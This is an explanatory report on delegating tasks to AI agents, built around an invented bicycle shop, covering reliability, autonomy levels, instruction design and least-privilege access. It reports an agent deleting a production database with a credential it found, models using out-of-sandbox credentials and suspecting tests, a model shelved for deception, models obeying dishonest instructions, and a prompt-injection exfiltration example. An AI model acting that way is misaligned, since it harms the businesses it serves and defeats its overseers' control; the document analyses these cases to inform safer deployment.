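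Paid freelance projects are closer to what most principals want done. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave agents real projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

The success rate an agent needs depends on the task. A client who can judge the work in a minute loses little by rejecting a bad result, but one who cannot tell good accounts from bad will accept and pay for the bad ones too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, even though two of them lead Epoch's capability index.

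### Will it do the job every time?

A shop that places 200 orders a month needs an agent that consistently gets the same kind of order right. Reid and colleagues call this reliability and distinguish it from capability, which is the ability to succeed under given conditions. They warn that language models may respond differently when the wording changes slightly, lose track of long tasks and give inaccurate estimates of their confidence.

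Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) measured the reliability of customer-service agents with *τ-bench*, which checks whether an agent succeeds on every one of several tries at a task. The best agent of the time, now long out of date, completed about 60 per cent of the retail tasks on one try, but fewer than 25 per cent in all of eight tries. If it had had a 60 per cent chance of success on each try at every task, it would have passed all eight less than 2 per cent of the time (0.6⁸ ≈ 0.017). It did much better than that because it could nearly always do some tasks and almost never do others.

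METR saw the same pattern in GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Before trusting an agent, an owner can learn a lot by running a few typical orders several times each.

Each order also requires many actions, 20 in the invented shop. If each action succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time, errors are independent and nobody repairs them, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.995²⁰, or about 90 per cent. Roughly 19 of the month's 200 orders would then go wrong. To get 99 per cent of orders right, still with independent errors and no repairs, each action would have to succeed 99.95 per cent of the time.

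Real agents can do better or worse than this model predicts. An agent sees the result of each action, so it can reload a page that failed or correct a mistyped quantity, which makes the 90 per cent figure too pessimistic. But errors are not independent. An agent that misreads a part number at the start may compare prices, fill in the form and pay without another mistake, and still buy the wrong part.

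Errors may also cluster, which an average success rate doesn't show. The shop's 4,000 monthly actions would contain about 20 errors. If these occur separately, they spoil about 19 orders, but if they occur five at a time, they spoil only four, probably more badly. If most of the failures come from one supplier's confusing website, the owner can order from that supplier by hand and let the agent handle the others.

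### What a buyer can find out

Sellers publish little that would help with these decisions. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, recording up to 45 facts about each. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. They could document third-party testing for only three.

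Business automation products, the kind the invented shop would probably buy, had the largest gaps in public safety information. Staufer and colleagues found nothing public for 66 per cent of the safety-related entries on these products, compared with 44 per cent for chat products. According to the AI Agent Index website, only four of the 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy had disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

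The index is based on public information and correspondence with the companies, and its compilers did not test the agents. A company may have run tests that it never published. The compilers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies responded with substantive comments. The information is also nearly a year old. METR's later work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows that outside testing of models continues, but METR ran the model in its own harness, so a buyer of another product built on it would still not know how that product behaves.

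Owners can do some testing themselves, but it takes more cases than many would guess. If an agent handles n representative orders without a mistake, its error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. An owner would therefore need about 300 orders without a mistake, or six weeks of the invented shop's business, to show that fewer than 1 per cent go wrong. After only 20 orders without a mistake, the error rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent.

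### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's freedom on a scale from level 1 to level 5, based on what is left for the user to do.

1. As an operator, the user directs the work and makes the decisions, and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user plans with the agent, and they divide up the work and carry it out together.
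3. As a consultant, the user answers questions about preferences or expertise while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user steps in only when the agent is stuck or wants to do something risky.
5. As an observer, the user can watch the agent and stop it, but the agent does not ask for anything.

Even a very capable agent can work at level 1, because the right level depends on what could go wrong. Approval suits an action that a person can judge at a glance, such as a payment of $900 to an unfamiliar supplier. It helps much less when the goal is uncertain, because by the time the agent asks, it has already acted on its own guess about what the user wanted. A user in the consultant role can clarify the goal earlier. If the result is hard to verify, even a conscientious approver may have only the agent's own summary to go on, so collaborating on the work is safer.

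Applied to the invented shop, this gives a different role for each part of the job.

| Task in the invented shop | Main difficulty | Owner's role |
|---|---|---|
| Compare prices for a part | Little can go wrong, and checking is easy | Observer |
| Reorder a familiar part | The shop may have to pay for a return | Observer, or approver for large orders |
| Replace a discontinued part | Someone has to know what fits | Consultant |
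| Sign a one-year supply contract | Mistakes are costly and hard to undo | Operator |

Commercial products do not always make these distinctions easy to see. Staufer and colleagues applied the same five levels and found that ordinary chat assistants worked at levels 1 to 3, while browser agents worked at levels 4 and 5. Once started, Perplexity's Comet carried on without asking for approval. Business platforms kept people closely involved in designing an agent, but the finished agent often ran at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an event such as a new email. ChatGPT Agent's work ranged from answering questions to acting on websites, all in a single window, so its users might not anticipate which requests would have real effects.

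Defaults matter for the same reason. HubSpot's Breeze agents required approval unless the customer turned it off, but agents with automatic triggers could run without it. A buyer who knows only that a product "supports human approval" does not know what level of autonomy it will run at.

### When a review pays for itself

Approvals take time, so an owner who reviews everything may spend more than the mistakes would have cost. Suppose 1 per cent of the invented shop's 200 monthly orders are wrong, reviewing one costs $1 of somebody's time, and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors. Reviewing every order then costs $200 a month and catches an average of 1.6 errors. That is $200/1.6 = $125 for each error caught, so reviewing every order saves money only when a wrong order would cost the shop more than $125.

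In general, the break-even loss is r/(p × c), where r is the cost of a review, p is the chance that an order is wrong and c is the share of errors the reviewer catches. A wrong order rarely costs the shop its full price, which averages $150. If the shop can return the chains for $15 postage and a few minutes of work, reviewing every order wastes money, though it might be worthwhile if each wrong order lost the full $150.

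The break-even loss is sensitive to the assumptions. At $30 an hour, $1 covers a two-minute review. If a proper review takes ten minutes, it costs $5 and the break-even rises to $625. If a $1 review catches only 40 per cent of errors, the break-even is $250. The 1 per cent error rate also assumes that the agent repairs most of its mistakes. If 9.5 per cent of orders went wrong, as in the calculation without repairs, a $1 review would be worth its cost for any loss above about $13.

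A sensible owner would therefore review some orders and skip others. If 5 per cent of orders from new suppliers are wrong, for example, it pays to review any such order above $25. Ordinary code can pick out new suppliers and unusually large orders for review.

The formula counts only losses that fall on whoever uses it. If the agent orders the wrong brake pads and a mechanic fits them, a customer may be injured, but a shop that counts only return postage leaves that harm out. The average loss can also be low even when a rare error would be disastrous. Both are reasons to review orders for safety-critical parts even if, by the formula, a review isn't worthwhile.

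### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reject the highest level of autonomy and favor agents over which people keep some control. They grade systems by how much the model controls, from those where its output has no effect on what the program does next to those where it writes and runs new code by itself. After weighing the benefits and risks at each level against values such as safety, privacy and trust, they conclude that the risks to people grow as users give up control. Safety worries them most, because a failure there can cost lives. They cite, among other examples, a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported over 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people averted a catastrophe by checking other warning systems.

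Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion for more practical reasons. They argue that fully autonomous agents invent facts, misread vague instructions and leave it unclear who is responsible for harm. A person working alongside the agent can correct the facts and clarify the instructions. They also note that evaluations rarely measure how much of the person's time and effort this takes, and that different people may get different results from the same system.

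The alternative is graduated autonomy, in which the level depends on the task and may rise as evidence accumulates. Tomašev and colleagues argue that oversight should match the task and change with circumstances. An agent that only compares prices can run at level 5 without endangering anyone, and a rule against all level 5 agents would require a person to watch it for no clear benefit. Risk also depends on what an agent can reach. An agent that holds the invented shop's payment card and occasionally asks for approval poses more risk to the shop than an unsupervised one that can only read web pages. The claim that more autonomy brings more risk is most convincing when the task and the tools stay the same.

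Mitchell and colleagues have a good answer to part of this, because their claim is about what people should build. One shop owner may choose the level of autonomy carefully, but a product that can run without approval is also available to owners who won't. The HubSpot setting is a small example. Graduated autonomy relies on thousands of deployers choosing sensibly, often with very little published evidence about the product.

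The two positions are closer on extreme cases. Tomašev and colleagues think fully autonomous agents would have to be trusted with moral decisions, which people may never choose to allow. The disagreement is harder to resolve for ordinary commercial agents, where the question is whether deployers can be left to set the level of autonomy or builders should make some levels unavailable. The argument for graduated autonomy is stronger when work is cheap, reversible and checkable. For irreversible actions that could injure people, a limit that the deployer cannot switch off looks wiser, since the injured person had no say in the setting.

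### The same argument in 1997

Computer scientists had a version of this dispute long before language models. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, who coined the term direct manipulation, debated Pattie Maes at two conferences in 1997. The magazine *interactions* published the edited debates as *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*.

Shneiderman wanted software to be predictable and to leave people in control, so that they could take responsibility for what they did with it. He preferred to give users better tools, such as his group's system for finding a house, in which users moved sliders for features such as price and number of bedrooms and immediately saw the matching houses on a map. Maes replied that there was too much changing information, and there were too many tasks, for people to handle everything themselves. A tool like the house map still needs someone to operate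 it. But she wanted users to keep control, with the ability to understand what an agent does and decide how much to hand over. She saw agents as complementary to direct manipulation tools like the map.

AI agents have strengthened both arguments. Shneiderman's worry about predictability applies more to them than to Kasbah's agents, which haggled according to a formula. Maes's case is stronger because an agent can now also write to the seller, compare surveys and arrange a viewing, which no set of sliders can do. On the scale of five roles, Shneiderman's preferred software is near the operator end and the agents Maes hoped for are closer to the observer end.

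The main difference is who bears the risk. The 1997 debate was mostly about programs that helped users manage their mail, choose films or look for a house, so someone who accepted an unpredictable assistant mainly put their own affairs at risk. Mitchell and colleagues are concerned with risks to people in general, including those who never agreed to deal with an agent.

Shneiderman later argued in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that a design can combine high automation with high human control. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure but lets the photographer choose the picture. The invented shop could try something similar by having its agent search every supplier and fill a basket, which the owner checks and pays for once a week. The owner would review about 46 orders at once instead of being interrupted for each one, but parts would arrive later and a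 busy owner might only skim the list.

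## Telling the agent what to do

In the invented bicycle shop, the old ordering program needed a complete rule, but the AI agent accepts a short request. This saves the owner effort, but the agent may fill in missing details in ways the owner would not have chosen.

### Open and closed delegation

*Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, a 1999 paper by Falcone and Castelfranchi on cooperation between people and software agents, calls these two ways of handing over a job closed and open delegation. In closed delegation, the principal specifies the task completely and the agent only carries it out. In open delegation, the principal specifies a result, or an action in general terms, and the agent has to find the steps. The paper represents a task as a pair (α, g), where α is an action and g is its intended result. The shop's old rule fixes α, while the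 wish for a well-stocked shop gives only g. Many instructions fall between the two.

An instruction can also be open about timing. "Order chains when we are running low" leaves the agent to decide what counts as low.

Falcone and Castelfranchi saw open delegation as often necessary, because a principal can't specify steps that depend on local, current information. An owner who writes instructions on Monday does not know which supplier will run out of chains on Thursday. But an agent free to plan and choose is less likely to do exactly what the principal expected.

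### From rules to ordinary language

A rule doesn't include the reason for it. The hypothetical shop's old program had no record of why the owner chose supplier A, so it kept buying from A after the reason no longer applied.

A person can show an agent what to do through examples, but the examples don't show which of their features matter. Maes's mail assistant in the 1990s learned by watching what its user did with messages. If a shop owner who had bought too many inner tubes every spring trained a program on past orders, the program would learn to overbuy as well.

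A goal does not specify the method or anything else it does not measure. For example, a program whose only goal is to spend less on parts could meet that goal best by buying none.

A principal can combine rules, examples, goals and reasons in ordinary language, and so in theory could leave very little out. But someone typing into an empty text box gets no reminder of what to include. Kasbah's web form had a field for the lowest acceptable price, so every seller had to think about one. The owner of the invented shop typed one sentence and gave no spending limit.

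Most gaps of this kind are oversights, but some are convenient for the principal, because a principal who never specifies the method does not have to ask for anything improper.

### What people request when they can be vague

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people are more dishonest when they delegate to AI. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. The rolls totalled 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents and a report of ten sixes paid 60.

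In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it. The team randomly assigned them to one of four methods.

| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported the ten rolls | About 95% |
| Rules | Chose what the program should report for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Examples | Trained the program on one of three sets of past reports, which were honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest | About 50% |
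| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In the second study, which had 801 participants, those in the three delegation groups could choose whether to use the program. About half did, whatever the method, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

The 15 per cent figure needs some care because Köbis and colleagues counted only the "maximize accuracy" end of the seven-setting dial as honest, so a person who picked a setting at random would have counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time. But confusion alone does not explain the result. At least a third of those who cheated this way did so to the fullest extent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. Random settings would have produced about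 a sixth. The main pattern also held when the team compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's discomfort at seeing themselves as dishonest. A person who writes rules has to state the lie, for example by telling the program to report a 1 as a 6, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to. Agne Kajackaite, an economist outside the team, similarly said in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* that lying hurts people's image of themselves, and that nudging someone else towards a lie may hurt it less. Self-image can't be the whole explanation, because even people who wrote explicit rules cheated more than people who reported for themselves, which the team had not expected.

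Companies set vague profit goals too. The press release mentions two systems that probably nobody told to cheat: a ride-sharing algorithm that encouraged drivers to relocate to create a shortage and raise fares, and a rental-pricing tool that allegedly took part in unlawful price-fixing.

### How people and models respond to dishonest instructions

For the next study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, one set for a human agent and one for a chatbot. The writers said about 25 per cent of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as among people who wrote rules. They did not ask for clearly more cheating from the chatbot than from the person. Ordinary language therefore allowed vagueness but led to far less cheating than the dial. Some instructions were hard to classify, however, and independent readers thought that 40 per cent of them requested cheating.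 Scientific American quotes one participant who asked for the right thing, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

The agents' behaviour differed much more than the instructions did. Köbis and colleagues recruited another 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them a bonus for reporting what the principal had wanted, but they complied with only 42 per cent of requests for full cheating, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-4. In a later test of four models, Llama 3.3 complied with 79 per cent of such requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98 per cent.

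A second set of experiments used tax reporting instead of die rolls. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid 35 per cent of the declared amount to the Red Cross as tax. This time, 695 principals intended the machine to declare slightly less of their income than the human agent, 82.9 per cent compared with 85.0 per cent. When principals wanted no income declared, GPT-4 declared none in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 26 per cent for human agents.

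But in the tax game people and GPT-4 refused equally often, each declaring the full income in 35 per cent of these cases. Human agents compromised more, declaring part of the income 39 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for GPT-4. A human assistant may carry out only part of a bad instruction without openly refusing it, and a principal who switches to a model can lose that protection without noticing.

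The team also tried adding warnings. In the die-roll task, a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity had little effect on the three newer models. The most effective warning was a ban on the specific act, "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances", placed at the end of the principal's instructions. It cut the odds of full compliance with dishonest instructions, meaning the number of times a model complied for each time it did not, by more than 99 per cent. An equivalent ban in the tax game cut them by 94 per cent. The same ban worked less well in the system message, where a company would normally put it.

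Köbis and colleagues find this discouraging because one general warning in the system message would be far easier to apply widely than task-specific bans added to each user's instructions. It is good news for an honest principal, who can write a ban in one sentence. The invented shop's owner, for example, might want a low price without wanting the agent to make up a rival quote to get it.

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so the compliance rates are not reliable estimates for agents on sale now. The results on rules, examples and goals are less likely to be out of date, because those studies measured what people asked for when instructing simple programs.

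### How an agent fills the gaps

An AI agent's decisions depend on its prompt and on what the model learned in training about what people usually mean. Developers also train models to make particular assumptions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* is the company's public description of how its models should behave. In an earlier version (2025), the default was to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. This avoids many trivial questions, and nobody has to tell an ordering agent not to buy stolen parts. The assumption works less well for an unusual principal, such as a shop that restores 1970s racing bikes and wants parts most shops would consider obsolete.

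An agent can also use past conversations to fill gaps in its instructions, but this carries its own risks. OpenAI added a section on this to the Spec in October 2026. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that a model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. If the owner pays for express delivery once because a customer is leaving on holiday, the agent should not pay for it every time.

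An agent can follow an instruction literally and still defeat its purpose. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for help cleaning up a computer desktop and loses every file on it. In the invented shop, an agent with a limit of 150 dollars an order might split a 400-dollar order into three, each within the limit. The owner, who wanted to control spending, would then pay postage three times.

The opposite failure is doing more than the principal asked. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe several degrees of it. Suppose the owner asks for ten chains from supplier A. With literal help, the agent orders exactly those. With overhelp, it also orders matching sprockets. With critical help, it gets the ten chains from a cheaper supplier. With hyper-critical help, it orders nothing because it has noticed that the shop is short of cash.

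All of these could be useful, and Falcone and Castelfranchi think principals usually welcome such initiative. They also explain when it causes trouble. The owner may already have ordered sprockets by phone, so the shop gets two sets. The agent may be wrong about the result, and the sprockets may not fit. Or the purchase may turn out well even though the agent had no permission to make it.

The 2025 Model Spec is stricter about permission. An agent must keep to the scope it has agreed with the user and ask before going beyond it, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. It can advise a user on a conflict with a colleague but can't message the colleague on its own initiative. This is the better rule for anything that costs money or reaches other people. The owner can read a suggestion to buy the sprockets in a few seconds, but may have to return them if the agent buys them without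 asking.

Giving an agent more discretion makes it less likely to follow a bad instruction literally but more likely to do something nobody requested. In the October 2026 Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI argues that literal obedience fails in the cases nobody anticipated, where a capable model would be most useful. It also objects to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". As a compromise, OpenAI says the model should point out consequences the user may have missed and leave the decision to the user.

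### Developers' standing instructions

The Model Spec also determines which instruction takes priority when two conflict. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes the five levels of authority in the October 2026 version.

- **Root:** rules that no instruction in a conversation can override.
- **System:** rules that OpenAI sets for a particular product or age group, and that nobody outside OpenAI can change.
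- **Developer:** defaults that whoever builds the application can change.
- **User:** defaults that a user can switch off by explicit instruction.
- **Guideline:** defaults that give way when the context makes it clear that they should.

Instructions from people have levels as well. If the invented shop's agent ran on an OpenAI model, the agent builder's standing instructions would be at the developer level and the owner's at the user level. If the builder has capped every order at 1,000 dollars, the owner cannot lift the cap by asking. According to KIberblick, preferences the model has only inferred never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level.

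This ranking may let an employee override the business's owner. In the 2025 version, a later instruction replaced an earlier one at the same level, and Mowshowitz finds the ranking essentially unchanged in 2026. Suppose the owner sends the agent a message banning supplier C, and a mechanic later asks for brake pads from supplier C. If the product treats both of them as users, the mechanic's request may override the ban. The owner can avoid this by having the builder put the ban in the standing instructions.

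OpenAI also sets defaults for side effects, such as spending money or deleting files. Under the October 2026 version, a model needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user much more than the request implies, or that affect other people in ways social norms would not accept. In the same revision, OpenAI moved the side-effects principle from root to user level, so users can now override it explicitly, a change Mowshowitz regrets.

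In one of the Spec's worked examples, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first when a payee's bank details have changed. In another, a user who once asked for help resisting impulsive dessert orders now wants to order a lava cake. The agent should ask whether this is a deliberate exception, because placing the order at once would ignore the earlier request and refusing would give it too much weight.

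Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The bank details example supports that criticism, since almost any careful bookkeeper would ask. It is much less clear whether the shop's agent should ask when a supplier raises its prices by 8 per cent, and the owner is better placed than OpenAI to decide that.

Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the principles and rules of action in OpenAI's Model Spec. Rules help a principal because anyone can look them up and compare them with what the agent did. Good character may be more useful in a situation that no rule covers, but it is harder to check in advance. The two companies' aims partly overlap, since OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also calls for good judgement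 where instructions do not address a situation.

An agent may not always follow its developer's published standard. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's models do not fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind a revision, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour and cannot cover every situation. A model may also do the right thing in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. The owner should therefore write down anything important, even if the developer's defaults already seem to cover it.

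### A better instruction for the invented shop

The 2025 Model Spec required an agent and its user to agree on three things before the agent acted alone: which smaller goals it may pursue, what it may spend or affect, and when it must pause. "Keep the shop stocked cheaply" covers none of them properly. The owner could replace it with the lines below, which are written for a shop that still spends about $30,000 a month on all its parts and uses about five chains a month of the type the agent bought.

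| Line in the new instruction | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep common repair parts in stock so that customers do not have to wait. Look for the lowest price per part, including postage, but never hold more than three months' supply. | Buying 20 chains to save 3 dollars on each, when they would last four months | The shop misses some bulk discounts |
| Spend at most $300 on an order and $33,000 in a month on all parts together (we normally spend about $30,000). Do not split orders to stay under the limit. | One very expensive order, or many small mistakes that push the month's total more than 10 per cent above normal | The agent has to pass up a good $400 offer or wait for approval |
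| Buy only from the suppliers on my list. Do not sign contracts or start subscriptions. | Payments to unknown sellers and long commitments | A cheaper new supplier has to wait until the owner adds it |
| Do not tell suppliers anything untrue, including about other offers. | Made-up rival quotes | The agent may get a slightly worse price |
| Ask me if you cannot confirm that a part fits or if its price has risen by more than 10 per cent. Do not order it until I answer. | Parts that do not fit, and loyalty to a supplier that has doubled its prices | A repair may wait while the owner is busy |
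| Stop ordering and tell me if the stock list is more than two days old or a payment fails twice. These instructions expire at the end of the month. | Repeat orders based on old stock figures, and an agent that carries on after the shop's needs have changed | Shelves may run low, and the owner has to renew the instructions |

The new instruction still lets the agent choose when to order, how many to buy and which listed supplier to use, because those choices depend on current stock and prices. The owner has decided the parts where a mistake would be expensive or where the agent would have had to guess. The lines of the instruction can still conflict, for instance when only a 350-dollar order would avoid keeping a customer waiting, so the owner should add that the limits take priority over the purpose.

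The reason in the opening line is worth including even though it is not a command. If a supplier offers a cheaper chain with a six-week delivery time, the limits allow the agent to buy it, but an agent that knows the reason can work out that waiting that long would defeat the purpose.

A longer instruction is not always better. If the agent had to ask about every price rise above 1 per cent, the owner might get dozens of requests a month and start approving them without reading them. OpenAI gives the same warning about confirmations for trivial actions. An instruction to ask also helps only if the agent recognises when it applies. "Ask me if you are unsure" depends on how well the model can estimate its own uncertainty, while ordinary software can calculate whether a price has risen by 10 per cent.

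Before the agent starts, the owner can have it restate the job. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user asks the agent to book everything for a business trip to London. The agent first lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights, a total budget of 4,000 dollars and a 24-hour booking deadline, and asks for corrections. If the invented shop's first agent had done this, it might have said that it took "cheaply" to mean the lowest price per chain, and the owner could have corrected it before it bought 20.

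## Giving the agent an identity and limited permissions

The owner of the hypothetical bicycle shop has told the agent to spend at most $300 on an order, but the payment card allows charges of up to $20,000. The $300 limit is only a sentence in the prompt, and the model may not follow it. A card set to decline charges over $300 would enforce the limit even then.

Earlier software agents needed such limits less, because a program uses only the access its code calls for. The shop's old program could have held the same card for ten years and bought only parts from supplier A. Its unused access was still a risk, because someone who broke into the computer could exploit it. An AI agent chooses each action during the job, so it may use any file, password or account it can reach. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that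 an agent with broad access may use unexpected tools or data and delete entire datasets. Even an agent with narrow access may find a forgotten credential, such as an old password in a file, and use it to gain wider access.

The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It is easy to apply to the invented shop's old program, because the code shows that it needs the stock list and an account with supplier A. Nobody can list in advance everything the AI agent will need, because it may need a different website for every order. In a 2026 NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked the public how to set least privilege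 for an agent whose actions may not be fully predictable.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, points out that granting a flexible agent broad access in advance conflicts with least privilege. But if agents ask each time, users may face thousands of requests and start approving them by reflex. Attackers already exploit this reflex by sending someone login prompts until the person taps "approve". Even if an owner can't list everything the agent might do, they can identify the losses the business could not absorb and withhold the access that could cause them.

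### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live records. The founder, Jer Crane, described the events the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data. It used an access token, which works like a password for software, from a file unrelated to the task. The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored with the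 volume.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete data. The agent could therefore delete the volume, though nobody had authorized it to do so.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side and confirms that the token worked across the customer's whole account. Abdelwahab and Crane disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer one. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, which work only in one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

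Railway and Crane both have a point. Railway's narrower tokens restrict where they can be used, while Crane also wanted to restrict what a token can do there. If the web domains belonged to the production system, a token limited to production could presumably still have deleted the production volume, but a token limited to changing domains could not have.

PocketOS had also relied on written rules. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user had not requested. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the record in its prompt, so what Crane calls a confession is poor evidence of why the deletion happened. Crane argues more convincingly that rules in a prompt are only advisory, and that tokens and the services that accept them have to enforce the limits.

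Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway now waits 48 hours before finalizing deletions requested by software, as it already did for deletions made on its website.

### How often models overstep

Anthropic measures how often models use credentials or files from outside their sandbox by running them in one it has deliberately weakened. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent of scenarios and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5.

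That is a large improvement, but the figures don't measure how often a model oversteps in ordinary work, where the sandbox may be stronger and the model may have less reason to overstep. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was in a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Newer models do not always do better. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had shown more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. A deployer usually can't measure these problems before buying. Limits on access are useful because they don't depend on knowing how often the problems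 occur.

### Why the agent needs its own name

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use a person's login. The agent then has all of that person's access, and its actions can't be told apart from theirs in the logs. In *Your Agent Is Impersonating You*, Darinor (2026) describes an agent that uses an employee's token in a customer database. If a prompt injection (planted text that the agent obeys as an instruction) leads it to export the customer list at two in the morning, the export is logged as a legitimate one by the employee.

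Suppose the owner, a mechanic and the agent in the invented shop all use one login at supplier B. When 20 unwanted chains arrive, supplier B's records show only that the shop ordered them. The owner can't prove that the agent did it, and a mechanic who made the mistake could blame the agent. NIST warns that shared credentials undermine non-repudiation, which means having evidence strong enough that someone can't later deny an action. Sharing a login also makes the agent harder to stop, because the owner has to change the password, which locks out the mechanic too.

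Agents that run on someone's own computer, as many coding agents do, have the same problem, though it is less visible. NIST notes that such an agent may run commands as the user and reach whatever the user can, including tokens in ordinary files. South points out that agents that operate a web browser with a mouse and keyboard bypass the permission checks companies build for software, because they use the pages meant for people.

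The shop's old program could also have used the owner's login, but it followed only one rule, so the owner could have worked out why it placed any order. With an AI agent, the log may be the only way to find out what happened.

### Delegated access, step by step

Many services already let a person give software some access without handing over a password. The main standard is OAuth, which services use when they ask someone whether an app may see their calendar. If supplier B supported it fully, the invented shop's agent could get access as follows.

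1. The owner logs in on a page run by supplier B or by a login service that supplier B trusts. The agent never receives the password.
2. The page lists the access the agent wants, and the owner grants some of it, such as placing orders of up to $500 until tomorrow morning.
3. The login service issues a token that carries those limits and identifies both the owner and the agent.
4. The agent presents the token each time it places an order.
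5. Supplier B checks that the request comes from the agent it claims to come from, that the owner authorised that agent, and that this order is within the limits.
6. Supplier B accepts or refuses the order, and logs it under both names.
7. The token expires the next morning, or earlier if the owner revokes it.

A single token can name both the person who delegated a task and whoever is acting for them. Darinor traces this to token exchange, an extension of OAuth that has a separate field for each and has been stable since January 2020, before today's agents. In Darinor's view, most systems for running agents don't use it.

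Another weakness of an ordinary token is that it works for anyone who holds it, so the PocketOS agent could use one it had found. NIST recommends short-lived tokens and a method called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, in which the holder must prove that it also has a secret key. This protects against a stolen token, but it would not have helped PocketOS if the key had been in a file the agent could read.

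*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, January 2025) proposes building on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, a related standard for proving who someone is. New credentials would identify and describe the agent, so that a website can tell on whose behalf it acts. The paper also proposes translating permissions from ordinary language into access settings that people can audit. For example, the invented shop's owner could write "buy only from the suppliers on my list", and software would turn the sentence into a list of permitted payees. The software could translate the sentence wrongly, but the owner can read the list before the agent starts. If a model interpreted the sentence during the job instead, nobody could check its interpretation in the same way.

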